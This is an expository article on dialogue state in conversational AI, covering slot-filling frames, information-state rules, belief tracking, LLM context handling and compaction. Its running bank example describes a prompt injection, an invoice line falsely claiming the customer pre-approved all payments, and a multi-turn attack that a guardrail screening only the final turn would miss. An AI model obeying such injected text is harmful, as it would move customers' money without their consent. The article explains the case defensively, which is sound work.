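# Explicit dialogue state and implicit context in the safety of conversational AI

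## What dialogue state is and where a language model keeps it

Dialogue state is what currently holds in a conversation between a person and a computer system: what the person wants, which limits and permissions they have set, and which questions are still open. Older booking and banking assistants kept it in a written record, which they updated after each thing the user said and checked before doing anything. Most assistants built on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues, have no such record and work directly from the text of the conversation. The difference matters more now that these assistants send money, edit files and write to other people on a user's behalf, because a limit the user set earlier protects people only if it still affects what the assistant does.

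### Turns, transcripts and state

In *Conversation and its Structure*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a turn as a single contribution from one speaker. A session is one continuous interaction made of turns. Its transcript is the full text, including any calls the system made to outside tools, such as a payment service, and the results.

The state is different from the transcript, as one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples shows. A client on the phone to a human travel agent has a meeting in Seattle from the 12th to the 15th of May, and the agent starts looking for return flights on the 15th. The client asks what day of the week that is, learns that it is a Friday, and mentions perhaps staying until Sunday. The agent should now look for flights on the 17th, a date that nobody mentions but that a listener can work out from the transcript.

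Jurafsky and Martin's *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026), another chapter of the same textbook, gives the standard account of a system that does write the date down. The state covers all of the user's constraints so far, not only those in the latest sentence, and stores them in named fields called slots. When a user asks for a cheaper restaurant, the state is "price = cheap". When the user adds Thai food, somewhere downtown, the state becomes "price = cheap, food = Thai, area = centre". The question "Where is it?" then keeps all three values and adds a request for the address.

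Larsson and Traum give an older and wider definition in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit* (2000). They define the state of a dialogue as the information that distinguishes it from other dialogues, which accumulates from earlier actions and motivates future ones. They call this the "information state" and use "dialogue state" for a position in a scripted conversation, where each position permits a fixed set of next moves. Most of the disagreement about language models concerns the part of the definition about motivating future actions.

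### A bank assistant with a £200 limit

Suppose a bank's assistant can make payments, and a customer's session with it includes the four turns below. Only the customer's messages are numbered, and the omitted turns concern other business. The second column shows the transcript, and the columns to its right show a state record that a careful clerk might have kept alongside it.

| Source turn | Transcript | Value | Scope | Status after turn 9 |
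|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Never send more than £200 without asking me." | Ask above £200 | Every payment | In force |
| 4 | "For today's rent, up to £900 is fine." | No need to ask up to £900 | Rent, today only | In force, but irrelevant to the invoice |
| 6 | A pasted invoice, one line of which states that the customer has pre-approved all payments | All payments pre-approved | Every payment | Rejected: the claim comes from the invoice, not from the customer |
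| 9 | "Pay the invoice, £450." | Pay £450 | This invoice | On hold until the customer confirms |

The right action at turn 9 is to ask first, because the sum is over £200, the £900 exception covers only rent, and whoever wrote the invoice has no authority to waive the customer's limit.

Turn 1 is more sensibly read as a request for a second look at large sums, even when the customer has just ordered the payment and stated the amount. If the customer orders every payment and each order counts as consent, the limit would never apply. The invoice also contains a line that would remove that second look, which is another reason for care. Asking takes only one message, while a mistaken transfer may be hard to recover.

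An assistant that pays at once may have lost turn 1 from the text it was working from, stretched the rent exception to cover a different bill, or accepted the invoice as authority to pay. In every case £450 leaves the account, so the payment alone doesn't show which error occurred. The record would help to tell them apart, but its accuracy depends on whether the person, program or model that filled it in correctly judged that "today's rent" excludes invoices and that the line in turn 6 carries no authority.

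A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The invoice line becomes one if the assistant obeys it. A multi-turn attack spreads a manipulation over several turns, each of which may look harmless alone. A guardrail is a separate check that screens a model's inputs or outputs. If it screened only turn 9, its input would be an ordinary request to pay a bill.

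### What happens in a single model call

A language model usually carries nothing over from one reply to the next. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes most chat systems as stateless between turns, meaning that their only memory is the conversation history, which the software resends to the model with every new question. At turn 9, the bank's software resends turn 1 and everything since. This software is called the harness, the ordinary code around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its memory. The text the model receives for a given reply is its context.

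Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request, and adds that they can write the assistant's earlier turns themselves. So when a model's context shows the assistant making a promise at turn 3, that text is the only evidence the model has that the promise was made, and whoever controls the harness can write or change that text.

OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, though both OpenAI and Anthropic offer ways to store a conversation on their servers. OpenAI can store it under an identifier, so that the developer sends only the new message, but it still bills all the earlier tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) as input to each request. Anthropic has a trial feature in which its servers keep the conversation until five minutes after the last request. These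 features change who stores and sends the text, but the model still has to be given it.

Reprocessing a long history for every reply takes a lot of computation. A KV cache reduces this work by saving the "key" and "value" vectors, lists of numbers that the model computes for each token and refers back to when it processes later tokens. According to OpenAI, its prompt cache stores these numbers and not the text, and a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, enforces the match by cutting the text into blocks and giving each block a fingerprint computed from its own tokens and all the tokens before it, according to its documentation, *Automatic Prefix Caching*. If one word in turn 1 changes, the block containing it and all later blocks will no longer match.

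The KV cache is closer to a store of saved calculations than to a hidden memory of the session. If an entry has expired, the system recomputes it from the text, and vLLM's documentation states that reuse "won't change model outputs". The £200 limit therefore cannot persist in the cache after the harness has removed turn 1 from the context, because the shortened text no longer matches what the cache holds.

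Harnesses do remove material, so the context can differ from the transcript. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service for long tasks, makes a similar distinction in the heading "The session is not Claude's context window." (A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request.) The session, which corresponds to the transcript, is a log outside the model that keeps every event, and developers can only add to it. The harness fetches parts of this log, may rework them, and passes the result to the model. When the material exceeds the context window, some of it has to be cut, and one common remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary.

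Designers sometimes discard text long before space runs out. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) quotes a technical report from the developer DeepSeek on how its V3.2 model handled its own written reasoning. The reasoning stayed in the context while the model worked through the results of tool calls, and the harness discarded it when the user sent a new message. DeepSeek says this forced the model to rebuild its problem-solving state from scratch, and the company changed the policy in V4 for long tasks with tools. Under the older policy, the bank's assistant might correctly reason at turn 6 that the line in the invoice has no authority, but not mention this in its reply. By turn 9 the harness would have discarded that conclusion but kept the invoice in the context.

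### Explicit, inspectable, governing

A dialogue state is explicit when the system stores it as a separate record outside the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It is implicit when it exists only in how the model processes its context. A state is inspectable when a person or program that did not produce it can read it. It is governing when changing it changes what the system does.

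These properties came together in the older systems. In Larsson and Traum's toolkit, the state was a module that other parts of the program could inspect and update. Rules applied to its contents, such as the agenda, picked the next move, so changing the agenda changed the conversation. If the top item on the agenda was to find out the user's destination, the system asked for it. Another rule then took that item off the agenda and put the question on a stack of questions under discussion, which let the system interpret the one-word reply "Malvern" as a destination.

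State in a system built on a language model can be explicit and governing without being inspectable, as it is in OpenAI's version of compaction. When a conversation passes a set length, the server replaces older content with an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item carries forward the state that later turns need, and a developer who resends the history may drop whatever came before it. If the bank used this feature between turns 6 and 9, the £200 limit might be intact inside the item, weakened to a preference, or missing, and the bank could not find out by reading it. The KV cache is just as unreadable, but anyone with the text can rebuild it, whereas no one can rebuild the compacted item if the harness has discarded the old turns.

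Conversely, a record can be readable by anyone and may still have no effect. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) discuss StateAct, an earlier method that prompts a model to write out its goal and state at every step. They point out that nobody tested whether this self-description could replace the history. While the history is also in the context, the model could be acting on either. A bank assistant could display "Limit: £200, ask first" on the customer's screen and still send the £450.

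In principle, a simple test is to change the record from £200 to £500, leave everything else alone, and tell the assistant to pay £450. If it now pays without asking, the record controls whether it asks. If it still asks, its caution comes from somewhere else, presumably turn 1.

Chittepu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by taking the history away. An ordinary agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, chooses its action at step *t* from the whole sequence of observations *o* and actions *a* so far:

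*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

They put in its place a state that a short program φ updates from the previous state, the newest observation and the last action:

*s*ₜ = φ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The model receives *s*ₜ and its task instruction but not the raw history, so it can use only what the state records of that history. An automated search produced the program, which is written in ordinary, readable Python. In two simulated environments, the average input to the model fell by up to 71% in one and 57% in the other. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3).

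This is good evidence that a small written state can be enough to complete a task, but weaker evidence about safety, because the search rewarded finishing the task and penalised long inputs. Such a search would keep a customer's payment limit in the state only if the score counted exceeding it as a failure.

A transcript can be readable without making the dialogue state clear. Barry and Hines asked 17 people, 15 of them technology professionals, to correct or constrain conversations in a standard chat and in a prototype that rewrites earlier turns at the user's request. Participants found it easier to tell which assumptions and constraints were in effect in the prototype. In a handful of sample conversations from the standard chat, an average of 71.4% of the tokens were superseded or irrelevant. The samples all involved a change of mind, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday chats,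 but it suggests how much sifting a reader of the transcript may have to do. A bank that used rewriting would no longer have the customer's original words, and Barry and Hines note that an editable history complicates accountability.

### Three positions

One approach is to keep an explicit state and use it to control the system, so that at turn 9 ordinary code compares £450 with the recorded limit before any money moves. A second is to leave the state in the transcript. The full history is "sufficient by construction", as Chittepu and colleagues put it, because nobody has deliberately discarded anything, whereas a form with fixed fields can hold only what its designer thought to include. The third is to read the state out of the model's activations, typically with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property there. The appeal is that the model's behaviour depends on its internal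 representation of the situation, which may match neither the form nor a fair reading of the transcript.

The positions disagree on questions that experiments can at least partly settle, such as whether writing "ask above £200" into a record makes a model ask, and how much of turn 1 is left after a harness shortens the conversation. It is also unclear which kind of state gives a monitor the best chance of noticing an attacker who works slowly, over dozens of innocuous turns. The author of the invoice might also target the record itself and get "all payments pre-approved" entered as a fact. If the £450 is paid, someone at the bank will have to reconstruct why from whatever the system kept, though the customer may have preferred that it keep less.

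## The case for an explicit state that drives the system

Designers of early dialogue systems wrote the state down because their programs had nothing else to act on. A travel program of the 1970s recorded what a customer wanted in a form because it could not work this out by rereading the conversation. The form determined what the program asked next and when it had enough information to make a booking. An explicit state can also make a system safer, because if everything the system does has to pass through a small record, a person or a simple program can check that record before any payment is made.

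### Frames and slots

GUS, the Genial Understander System, was an experimental travel agent program that Daniel Bobrow and five colleagues described in 1977. Maas's Stanford lecture slides, *Dialog system design* (2022), reproduce the first page of their paper. GUS could arrange only a simple return trip to a single city in California. Its designers saw advantages in such a narrow subject, because it made what clients would say roughly predictable and let the program steer the conversation towards things it could handle.

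GUS kept the details of the trip in a frame, a set of slots that together describe a task. Each slot accepts one type of value, such as a city or a time, and a type can have its own structure. A date in GUS was a small frame with a month name, a day between 1 and 31, a year, and a day of the week. In the simplest frame-based systems, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them, each slot also has a ready-made question. The program asks the question for each empty slot, queries a database once the frame is full, and reports the result.

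A frame is more flexible than a scripted system, which asks its questions in a fixed order and ignores or misreads anything that doesn't directly answer the current one. With a frame, a client who gives three details in one sentence fills three slots, and the program can skip those questions. In a recorded conversation that Maas includes, GUS asks what time the client wants to leave, and the client replies that he must be in San Diego before 10 am. Although this is an arrival time rather than a departure time, GUS then offers a flight that lands at 9.15.

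Jurafsky and Martin credit GUS with founding the approach that dominated commercial dialogue systems for more than 30 years, and Maas noted in 2022 that Amazon's Alexa still roughly followed it. For the bank in the running example, the approach is weak because a full frame shows only that the system has enough information to act. By turn 9 the system has the payee and the amount, £450, so a program that acts on full frames would make the payment. To prevent this, the designer has to add a slot for the customer's limit and a rule that checks it.

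### Rules that change the record

Larsson and Traum made such rules a separate part of the system. A designer who follows their information-state approach has to specify five things:

- the information to keep, such as beliefs, obligations or plans
- the data structure for each piece, such as a set or a stack
- the "dialogue moves", such as asking and answering, that trigger changes
- the update rules that make the changes
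- a strategy for choosing among rules when several apply

Their sample record separates private information from shared information. The private part holds the system's own beliefs and its agenda of things to do. The shared part holds what the system takes both speakers to accept, the questions under discussion, and the latest move. Each update rule then has conditions, which the record must meet, and effects, which change it. Written out in this form, the rule that moves a question from the agenda to the questions under discussion is:

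If the latest move was to ask question *Q*, and the top item on the agenda is to raise *Q*, the system adds *Q* to the questions under discussion and removes that item from the agenda.

When the user replies, another rule checks that the answer fits the topmost question. If it does, the rule removes the question and adds the answer to the shared beliefs. The system therefore records an answer only after a rule has matched it to a question.

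The bank could write its safeguard in the same form. The rule would put a confirmation question at the top of the agenda under three conditions: a pending payment exceeds the customer's limit, no recorded exception covers it, and the customer has not confirmed it. At turn 9 all three conditions hold, so the assistant asks. Anyone can later check why it asked by looking up the rule and the values that satisfied it. Larsson and Traum argue that such rules make a system's behaviour more transparent than most procedural programs do, and make it easier to try out different strategies.

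The order of the rules also matters. One strategy that Larsson and Traum consider is to apply the first rule that fits and repeat until none does. They warn that a designer may need to adapt the rules to the strategy to get the right sequence. If the bank's list put the rule for paying complete orders above the rule for confirming large ones, the system would send the £450 before it reached the confirmation rule.

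### Keeping more than one possibility open

Rules like these depend on the system correctly recognising what the user said. Speech recognisers in telephone systems made frequent mistakes and could not reliably detect them. From about 2000, researchers including Jason Williams and Steve Young responded by treating the true state as hidden. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews the resulting methods, which explicitly model the system's uncertainty so that recognition errors do less damage.

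A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions change the state of the world and earn rewards. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and has to infer it from evidence. In a dialogue, the hidden state includes what the user wants, the evidence is whatever the recogniser returns, and the actions include asking questions. The system therefore stores a belief state, a probability for every possible dialogue state, and revises it after each turn.

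Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013), in *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, used this model for a tour guide to the Forbidden City and give the revision as follows:

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the old belief that the state is *s*, *a* is what the system just did, and *o* is what it then observed. The sum gives the probability of the new state *s*′ before the observation, allowing for the chance that the state changed. The term in front of it is the probability of the observation if *s*′ is the true state. The divisor only makes the new beliefs add up to one.

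Suppose the bank's customer sets the limit by telephone, and the system assigns equal probability to £200 and £2,000 before it receives the answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that a user's goal stays the same until the system has dealt with the request. Under that assumption, the sum equals the old belief, and each update is a multiplication followed by a division.

| | Limit is £200 | Limit is £2,000 |
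|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | .5 | .5 |
| Probability of hearing "two hundred" | .6 | .2 |
| Product | .30 | .10 |
| Belief after dividing by .40 | .75 | .25 |
| Probability of hearing "yes" when asked to confirm £200 | .9 | .1 |
| Product | .675 | .025 |
| Belief after dividing by .70 | .964 | .036 |

The probabilities of hearing "two hundred" don't add up to one because each is based on a different assumption about the customer. If the limit is £200, the recogniser returns "two hundred" 60% of the time and something else the other 40%.

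The system can also use these beliefs to decide when to ask again, once the designer has assigned scores to the outcomes. Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, assigned such scores for a small robot that walked about and picked up objects on command. The robot gained 6 points for doing the right thing and lost 6 for doing the wrong thing. When it asked for confirmation, it lost half a point if its guess was right and 1.5 points if it was wrong.

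Suppose the bank's system uses Lison's numbers and can ask at most one more question before it stores a limit. At a belief of .75, storing £200 now is worth .75 × 6 − .25 × 6 = 3.00 points on average. Asking first loses an average of .75 points. There is a .70 chance of a "yes", after which storing £200 is worth 5.57. There is a .30 chance of a "no", after which £2,000 is the likelier limit, at .75, and storing it is worth 3.00. Asking first is therefore worth .70 × 5.57 + .30 × 3.00 − .75 = 4.05 points, which is more than 3.00, so the system should ask.

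When its belief in £200 is .964, the system should not ask again. Storing £200 now is worth 5.57, while asking again first is worth 5.04. A "no" would return the belief to .75, and the system would still store £200. Since neither answer would change what it does, asking could only lower its score.

The result depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the evidence had pointed the other way and left the system with a belief of .964 in £2,000. If it stores £2,000 when the customer really said £200, payments like the £450 one will go out without a question. Suppose the bank sets the penalty for that error at 100 points and also lets the system store nothing, for a score of zero. Storing £2,000 immediately is now worth 2.21 points. Asking again first is worth 4.31, because the system would store nothing after a "no", so the confidence that was enough in the earlier case is too low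 here.

Jurafsky and Martin describe a simpler method that compares the recogniser's confidence with three thresholds. The system rejects the input if confidence is below the lowest threshold and confirms explicitly ("Is that correct?") if it is between the lowest and the middle. It confirms implicitly between the middle and the highest, by including the value in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"), and doesn't confirm above the highest. This method is much easier to build, but a single set of thresholds would apply equally to a payment limit and a preference for Thai food.

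The full method was hard to scale. Zhang and colleagues' example covered only two buildings and two facts about each, yet needed 40 states and 18 actions. Lison's robot had 2,112 states and 37 actions. Young and colleagues report that exact solutions are computationally intractable. In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) add that the practical approximations were limited to a single subject area, and that such models handled users' changes of mind poorly, for example from a French restaurant to an Italian one.

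### How accurate the record is

An explicit state can protect a user only if it is correct, and researchers in this tradition have measured the accuracy of their trackers for more than a decade. In the Dialog State Tracking Challenges, which began in 2013, research groups ran their trackers on the same recorded dialogues and compared the output with human labels. The first challenge used calls to a bus information service, and the second used restaurant searches in which callers could change their goals.

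Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, cite the second challenge for what became the usual measure, joint goal accuracy. It is the share of turns at which the tracker has every slot right:

JGA = (1/*N*) Σₜ 1[predicted state at turn *t* = correct state at turn *t*]

*N* is the number of turns, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two states match exactly and 0 otherwise. This test is strict. If a tracker gets each of 30 slots right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole state right on only .97³⁰ of turns, or about 40%. To reach 90%, it would need about 99.65% accuracy on each slot. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and many slots are empty and easy at any given turn. The state also covers the whole conversation, so a wrong value from turn 2 counts against every later turn until something corrects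 it.

Another drawback for safety is that the measure gives every slot the same weight. A tracker that records a £2,000 limit instead of £200 gets the same penalty as one that records the wrong part of town.

Much of the later work used MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations that Paweł Budzianowski and colleagues released in 2018. In a "Wizard of Oz" collection, a person secretly plays the part of the computer. A corrected version, MultiWOZ 2.1, has 10,433 dialogues and 71,484 turns across seven domains, according to *ESAINSTOD* (Teng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). One conversation may move from a hotel to a train to a restaurant, so the tracker has to keep several frames up to date at once.

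Neural networks took over filling the slots. One family of trackers, which van Niekerk and colleagues extended, turns the dialogue so far into a list of numbers for each slot, and turns each value the slot could take into its own list. It then compares the dialogue's list with each value's list and converts the similarities into probabilities. This preserves a belief over the possible values, but the designer has to specify them in advance.

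TRADE, which Chien-Sheng Wu and colleagues published in 2019, does not need such a list. For every slot, a small classifier first decides whether the user has given a value, has no preference, or has not mentioned the matter. If there is a value, the network writes it out word by word, either copying each word from the dialogue or choosing it from its vocabulary. It can therefore fill a slot with a hotel name that never appeared in its training data.

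SimpleTOD, by Ehsan Hosseini-Asl and colleagues (2020), gave the whole sequence of tasks to one language model. The model reads the conversation and writes the state as text. A program uses that text to query the database, and the model continues by writing the system's next action and then its reply. Teng and colleagues express the approach as a product of three probabilities:

*p*(*B* | *C*) × *p*(*A* | *C*, *B*, *E*) × *p*(*R* | *C*, *B*, *E*, *A*)

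*C* is the conversation, *B* the state, *E* the database result, *A* the action and *R* the reply. *C* appears in every term, so the model can still use the conversation when it picks an action. The written state controls the database query, but the action can follow the conversation even where it conflicts with the state. In GUS and the information-state systems, the conversation could affect the action only through the state.

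During this period, most researchers also moved away from trackers that produced a proper spread of probabilities, because trackers that made a single guess were more accurate. By 2021 the best trackers reached about 60% joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ, compared with about 50% for those that produced a spread. Van Niekerk and colleagues point out that the best trackers therefore had the state wrong at 40% of turns, and were "fully confident about their incorrect predictions". A system with only a single guess cannot do the calculation the bank used to decide when to ask again. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained several trackers, used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty, and compressed the group into one model. The part of the system that chooses actions performed better with both simulated and human users when it had access to these measures.

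Accuracy on MultiWOZ has improved slowly since. On version 2.1, Teng and colleagues list SimpleTOD at 55.8% and their own system, built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, at 58.7%. They also tested a version with no training on MultiWOZ. It got 63.0% of turns right when its context included the correct state from earlier turns, but only 26.9% when it had to rely on the states it had written itself. Building on its own mistakes therefore accounted for about half of the turns it got wrong. When the researchers also removed the description of the available slots and values, accuracy with self-written states fell to 7.1%.

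General-purpose models can do the task with instructions alone. Song and colleagues tested five of them on MultiWOZ 2.1 and scored each domain separately, which is more lenient than requiring every domain to be correct at once. GPT-4o averaged 57.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.1%. When they inserted remarks from a second person that were meant to leave the correct state unchanged, both models' scores fell by 3 to 4 points. These models date from 2024 and are far behind the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a tracker could achieve today. The drop caused by a second speaker is still relevant to the bank, where the pasted invoice is also text from someone other than the customer.

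### State as running code

Some researchers now combine language models with the older design by having the model fill in the record and ordinary code decide what to do with it. *PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea furthest by making the state a program. When a user asks for a flight to San Diego, the model writes a line of Python that sets the destination, and the system runs it. The state is the result of all the lines run so far. At each turn, the model adds to the program instead of working out the whole state again from the conversation.

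Running the code exposes some mistakes immediately. If the model writes `to_city` and the booking service has no such field, the line fails a check, and a second language model chooses the closest real field, `destination_city`. The system also keeps track of what it has just asked. If it requested a departure date and the model's new line doesn't contain one, it searches the conversation again with a direct question about the date. In the larger of the two versions, the check on field names raised joint goal accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the search for missing answers added another 1.6 points.

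Coca and colleagues tested PyTOD on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, where 77% of the test conversations involve a service whose description was absent from the training data. PyTOD scored 82.2% overall, with 92.1% on familiar services and 78.9% on unfamiliar ones. LDST, an earlier and much larger model, scored 84.5%, but its developers used their own scoring program, so the two overall scores are not strictly comparable.

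They also introduced a stricter measure, under which a turn counts as correct only if the state was also right at every earlier turn of the same task. This is because a real system would already have acted on an early mistake, even if the tracker later corrected it. PyTOD's score fell to 78.4% on this measure. The score of D3ST, a tracker of the same size that works out the state afresh at every turn, fell from 76.5% to 67.7%.

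Some of the remaining errors matter for transactions. With one car rental service, PyTOD got the search for available cars right 90% of the time but the reservation only 26% of the time. Coca and colleagues trace such failures to details that the system recorded for one step but did not carry over to the next. In the bank example, the equivalent would be recording the £200 limit correctly but leaving it out when preparing the payment.

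Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, use the language model only to translate what the user says into changes to a formal state and to put the system's decisions into words. Between these steps, code applies the developer's policy to the state and picks from a short list of acts, such as asking for a value, confirming one or reporting a result. The developer writes the policy as a worksheet, which lists the fields to fill, when each applies and the actions that follow. If a worksheet includes a "confirm" field, the system cannot carry out the associated action until the user has explicitly approved all the values.

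To interpret a new message, Genie's model receives the current worksheets and just one previous turn of conversation. The customer's limit from turn 1 would be available at turn 9 only if a worksheet recorded it. The record therefore governs behaviour much more firmly than in SimpleTOD, but the model cannot fall back on the transcript if the record is incomplete.

In one study, 62 participants reserved restaurants, submitted support tickets and enrolled in university courses. They reached their goal 82.8% of the time with Genie, and 21.8% of the time when the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, called the outside services by itself. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably do much better unaided. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explicit state, because it changed several things together, including the record, the policy code and the way the system looked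 up information. And it measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether the system refrained from doing what they had forbidden.

### Why a small record might be safer

The first safety benefit of an explicit state is that the customer can confirm it. A customer is unlikely to reread a long conversation to find out what the assistant took from it, but can easily check a line such as "Ask before any payment over £200, except today's rent, up to £900". In the telephone example, the chance that the limit was wrong fell from one in four before the confirmation to one in 28 after the "yes". PyTOD and Genie ask according to what is at stake, without estimating their own uncertainty in this way. PyTOD's simulated policy prompts it to confirm the details of every transaction, and Genie asks wherever the developer has included a confirm field. This is a sensible default for payments, particularly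 as modern trackers can be confident and wrong.

Typed values let ordinary code use the record. If the limit is stored as the number 200 and the payment as the number 450, a one-line comparison can hold the payment, and the same line can check every permission the record contains. The comparison doesn't depend on how the customer phrased the order or how persuasive the invoice was, as long as neither has altered the record.

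A record also makes testing easier. Whether the bank should stop and ask depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the payment is over the limit, whether an exception covers it, and whether the customer has confirmed it. The system should ask in only one of the eight possible combinations. A tester can quickly run all eight through the payment code, along with a payment of exactly £200. If a language model instead decides directly from the transcript, the possible inputs are all the conversations a customer might have, and a tester can only sample them. When Coca and colleagues evaluate PyTOD, they measure only whether the state is right, because a correct state guarantees that the system will take an action its policy allows.

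The separation also helps the bank locate the fault after a failure. If the £450 goes out and the record shows a limit of £200, the fault is in the rules. If the record shows £2,000, the fault is in the tracking, and the bank can look for the turn where the wrong value entered the record.

The record is also easy to correct. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a student decides to take a course for four units instead of three, and the system changes only one field. The system must first recognise that the user is making a correction. Jurafsky and Martin note that spoken corrections were harder to recognise than ordinary sentences, because frustrated users speak louder and exaggerate their words, which confuses speech recognisers. Text removes that problem, but the system still has to interpret messages such as "no, the other one".

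All of these benefits depend on the record holding the right values and the form having a field for what matters, and objections to fixed schemas start from these conditions. Confirmation is the main protection against wrong values, but it works only if people pay attention. Jurafsky and Martin describe explicit confirmation as time-consuming and awkward, and a bank that asks about everything may train its customers to approve without reading. A customer who wants a £200 limit but says yes to "Ask before any payment over £2,000" without noticing the extra zero has set the wrong limit, and the code will apply it to every later payment.

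## The case for leaving the state in the transcript

When a customer confirms the wrong limit, the bank's record is wrong, but turn 1 of the transcript still has the correct limit in the customer's own words. Supporters of the transcript conclude that an assistant should act on those words rather than on a summary. They argue that a summary can only lose information, that no form has a field for everything that matters, and that the rest of the system treats a mistaken entry as fact.

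### The sufficiency argument

Software that fills in a record has to work out each entry from the conversation. Call the history *h* and the record *s* = φ(*h*), and suppose some assistant acts well when it can see only *s*. A second assistant with access to *h* could fill in the same record for itself and then do exactly what the first one does. The best possible score *J* with the history is therefore at least as high as the best possible score with the record:

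max *J*(acting on *h*) ≥ max *J*(acting on *s*)

Information theory has a more general version, the data processing inequality. If *A* is the right action, then

*I*(*A*; *s*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *h*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, processing can reduce noise or make a calculation manageable, but it can't "create information out of thin air".

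Suppose one customer writes "Never send more than £200 without asking me", and another writes the same but adds "even if I've already told you to pay it". A form with a single limit field would contain "Ask above £200" for both, and only the transcript would preserve the difference. The second customer has settled what the assistant should do at turn 9, while the first has left it to the assistant's judgement.

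The inequality applies only if the record comes entirely from the conversation. If the customer also set a limit in the bank's app, a record that includes the limit has information the transcript lacks. The two sides can also be equal, if the record keeps every distinction that affects the right action. How much a record can safely leave out depends on the task. Chittepu and colleagues' compact states cut the model's average input by 95% on a long task in BabyAI, a simulated world, but by only 7% on a household task with two objects to find and put away. On a science task about forces, the state was 5% longer than the history. In the last two tasks, the program that their search produced kept something close to a list of recent events.

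A more serious difficulty is that the inequality compares the best possible readers, and a language model isn't one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plans they contain, but to anyone else the messages are useless until somebody decrypts them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a class of readers *V* with limited abilities. On this measure, computation can create usable information, and the data processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that in many cases

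*I*ᵥ(Φ(*X*) → *Y*) ≥ *I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*)

Here *X* is the original text, Φ(*X*) is a processed version, and *Y* is what the reader wants to predict. For the bank, *X* is the transcript, Φ(*X*) might be the line "Invoice payment: ask first", and *Y* is the right action. A model that loses track over 300 turns may still predict the right action from that one line.

How much this matters depends on the model. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tests models on small, controlled problems. In one, the model reads where three people are standing in a line, followed by up to ten statements that two of them swap places. It then has to say whether one person is to the left or right of another, so guessing is right about half the time. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time with no swaps but 54% after one, although it had all the information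 it needed. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps from one to ten.

Llama 3 70B, an open model of the same period, was right 52% of the time after ten swaps, and 84% when told to write out its reasoning. Writing down each new arrangement is close to keeping a state record inside the transcript. These results support the reply about limited readers for older models but weaken it for newer ones. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so there is no longer much reason to keep a record for short, clear histories. But these problems are easier than the bank's in one respect, because every statement in them is true and no speaker lacks the authority to make it. Conversations with many turns cause further failures.

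Even with better models, a record keeps its other advantage, which is that ordinary code can check it but can't check an interpretation. If an assistant concludes from the transcript that the customer would be happy to pay £450, code can't test that conclusion by comparing two numbers. The bank would need a second model to reread the conversation, and that model might make the same mistake. A supporter of the transcript could have the model extract the current limit at payment time and pass it to the code, so that nothing is fixed earlier than necessary. The code would then catch a payment above the extracted limit, but not a misreading of turn 1.

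### What a form leaves out

Bordes, Boureau and Weston acknowledge in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016) that slot-filling had proved reliable, but they consider it impossible for designers to list every feature that users might mention. Even conversations about hotels and restaurants don't always fit the form. In one conversation from the MultiWOZ collection, a user wants a hotel cheaper than Airbnb and suggests $100 a night, but the form allows only "cheap", "moderate" and "expensive" for price. When Zang, Rastogi and colleagues corrected the collection in *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020), they put "unknown" in the price field to show that the form could not express the request.

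Another user says "the hotel does not need to have internet though". This could mean the user doesn't want internet or doesn't care about it, and the form has a different value for each. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) give this as an example of why labelling is hard, and conclude that some information "will be inevitably lost" when people turn free conversation into a structured state.

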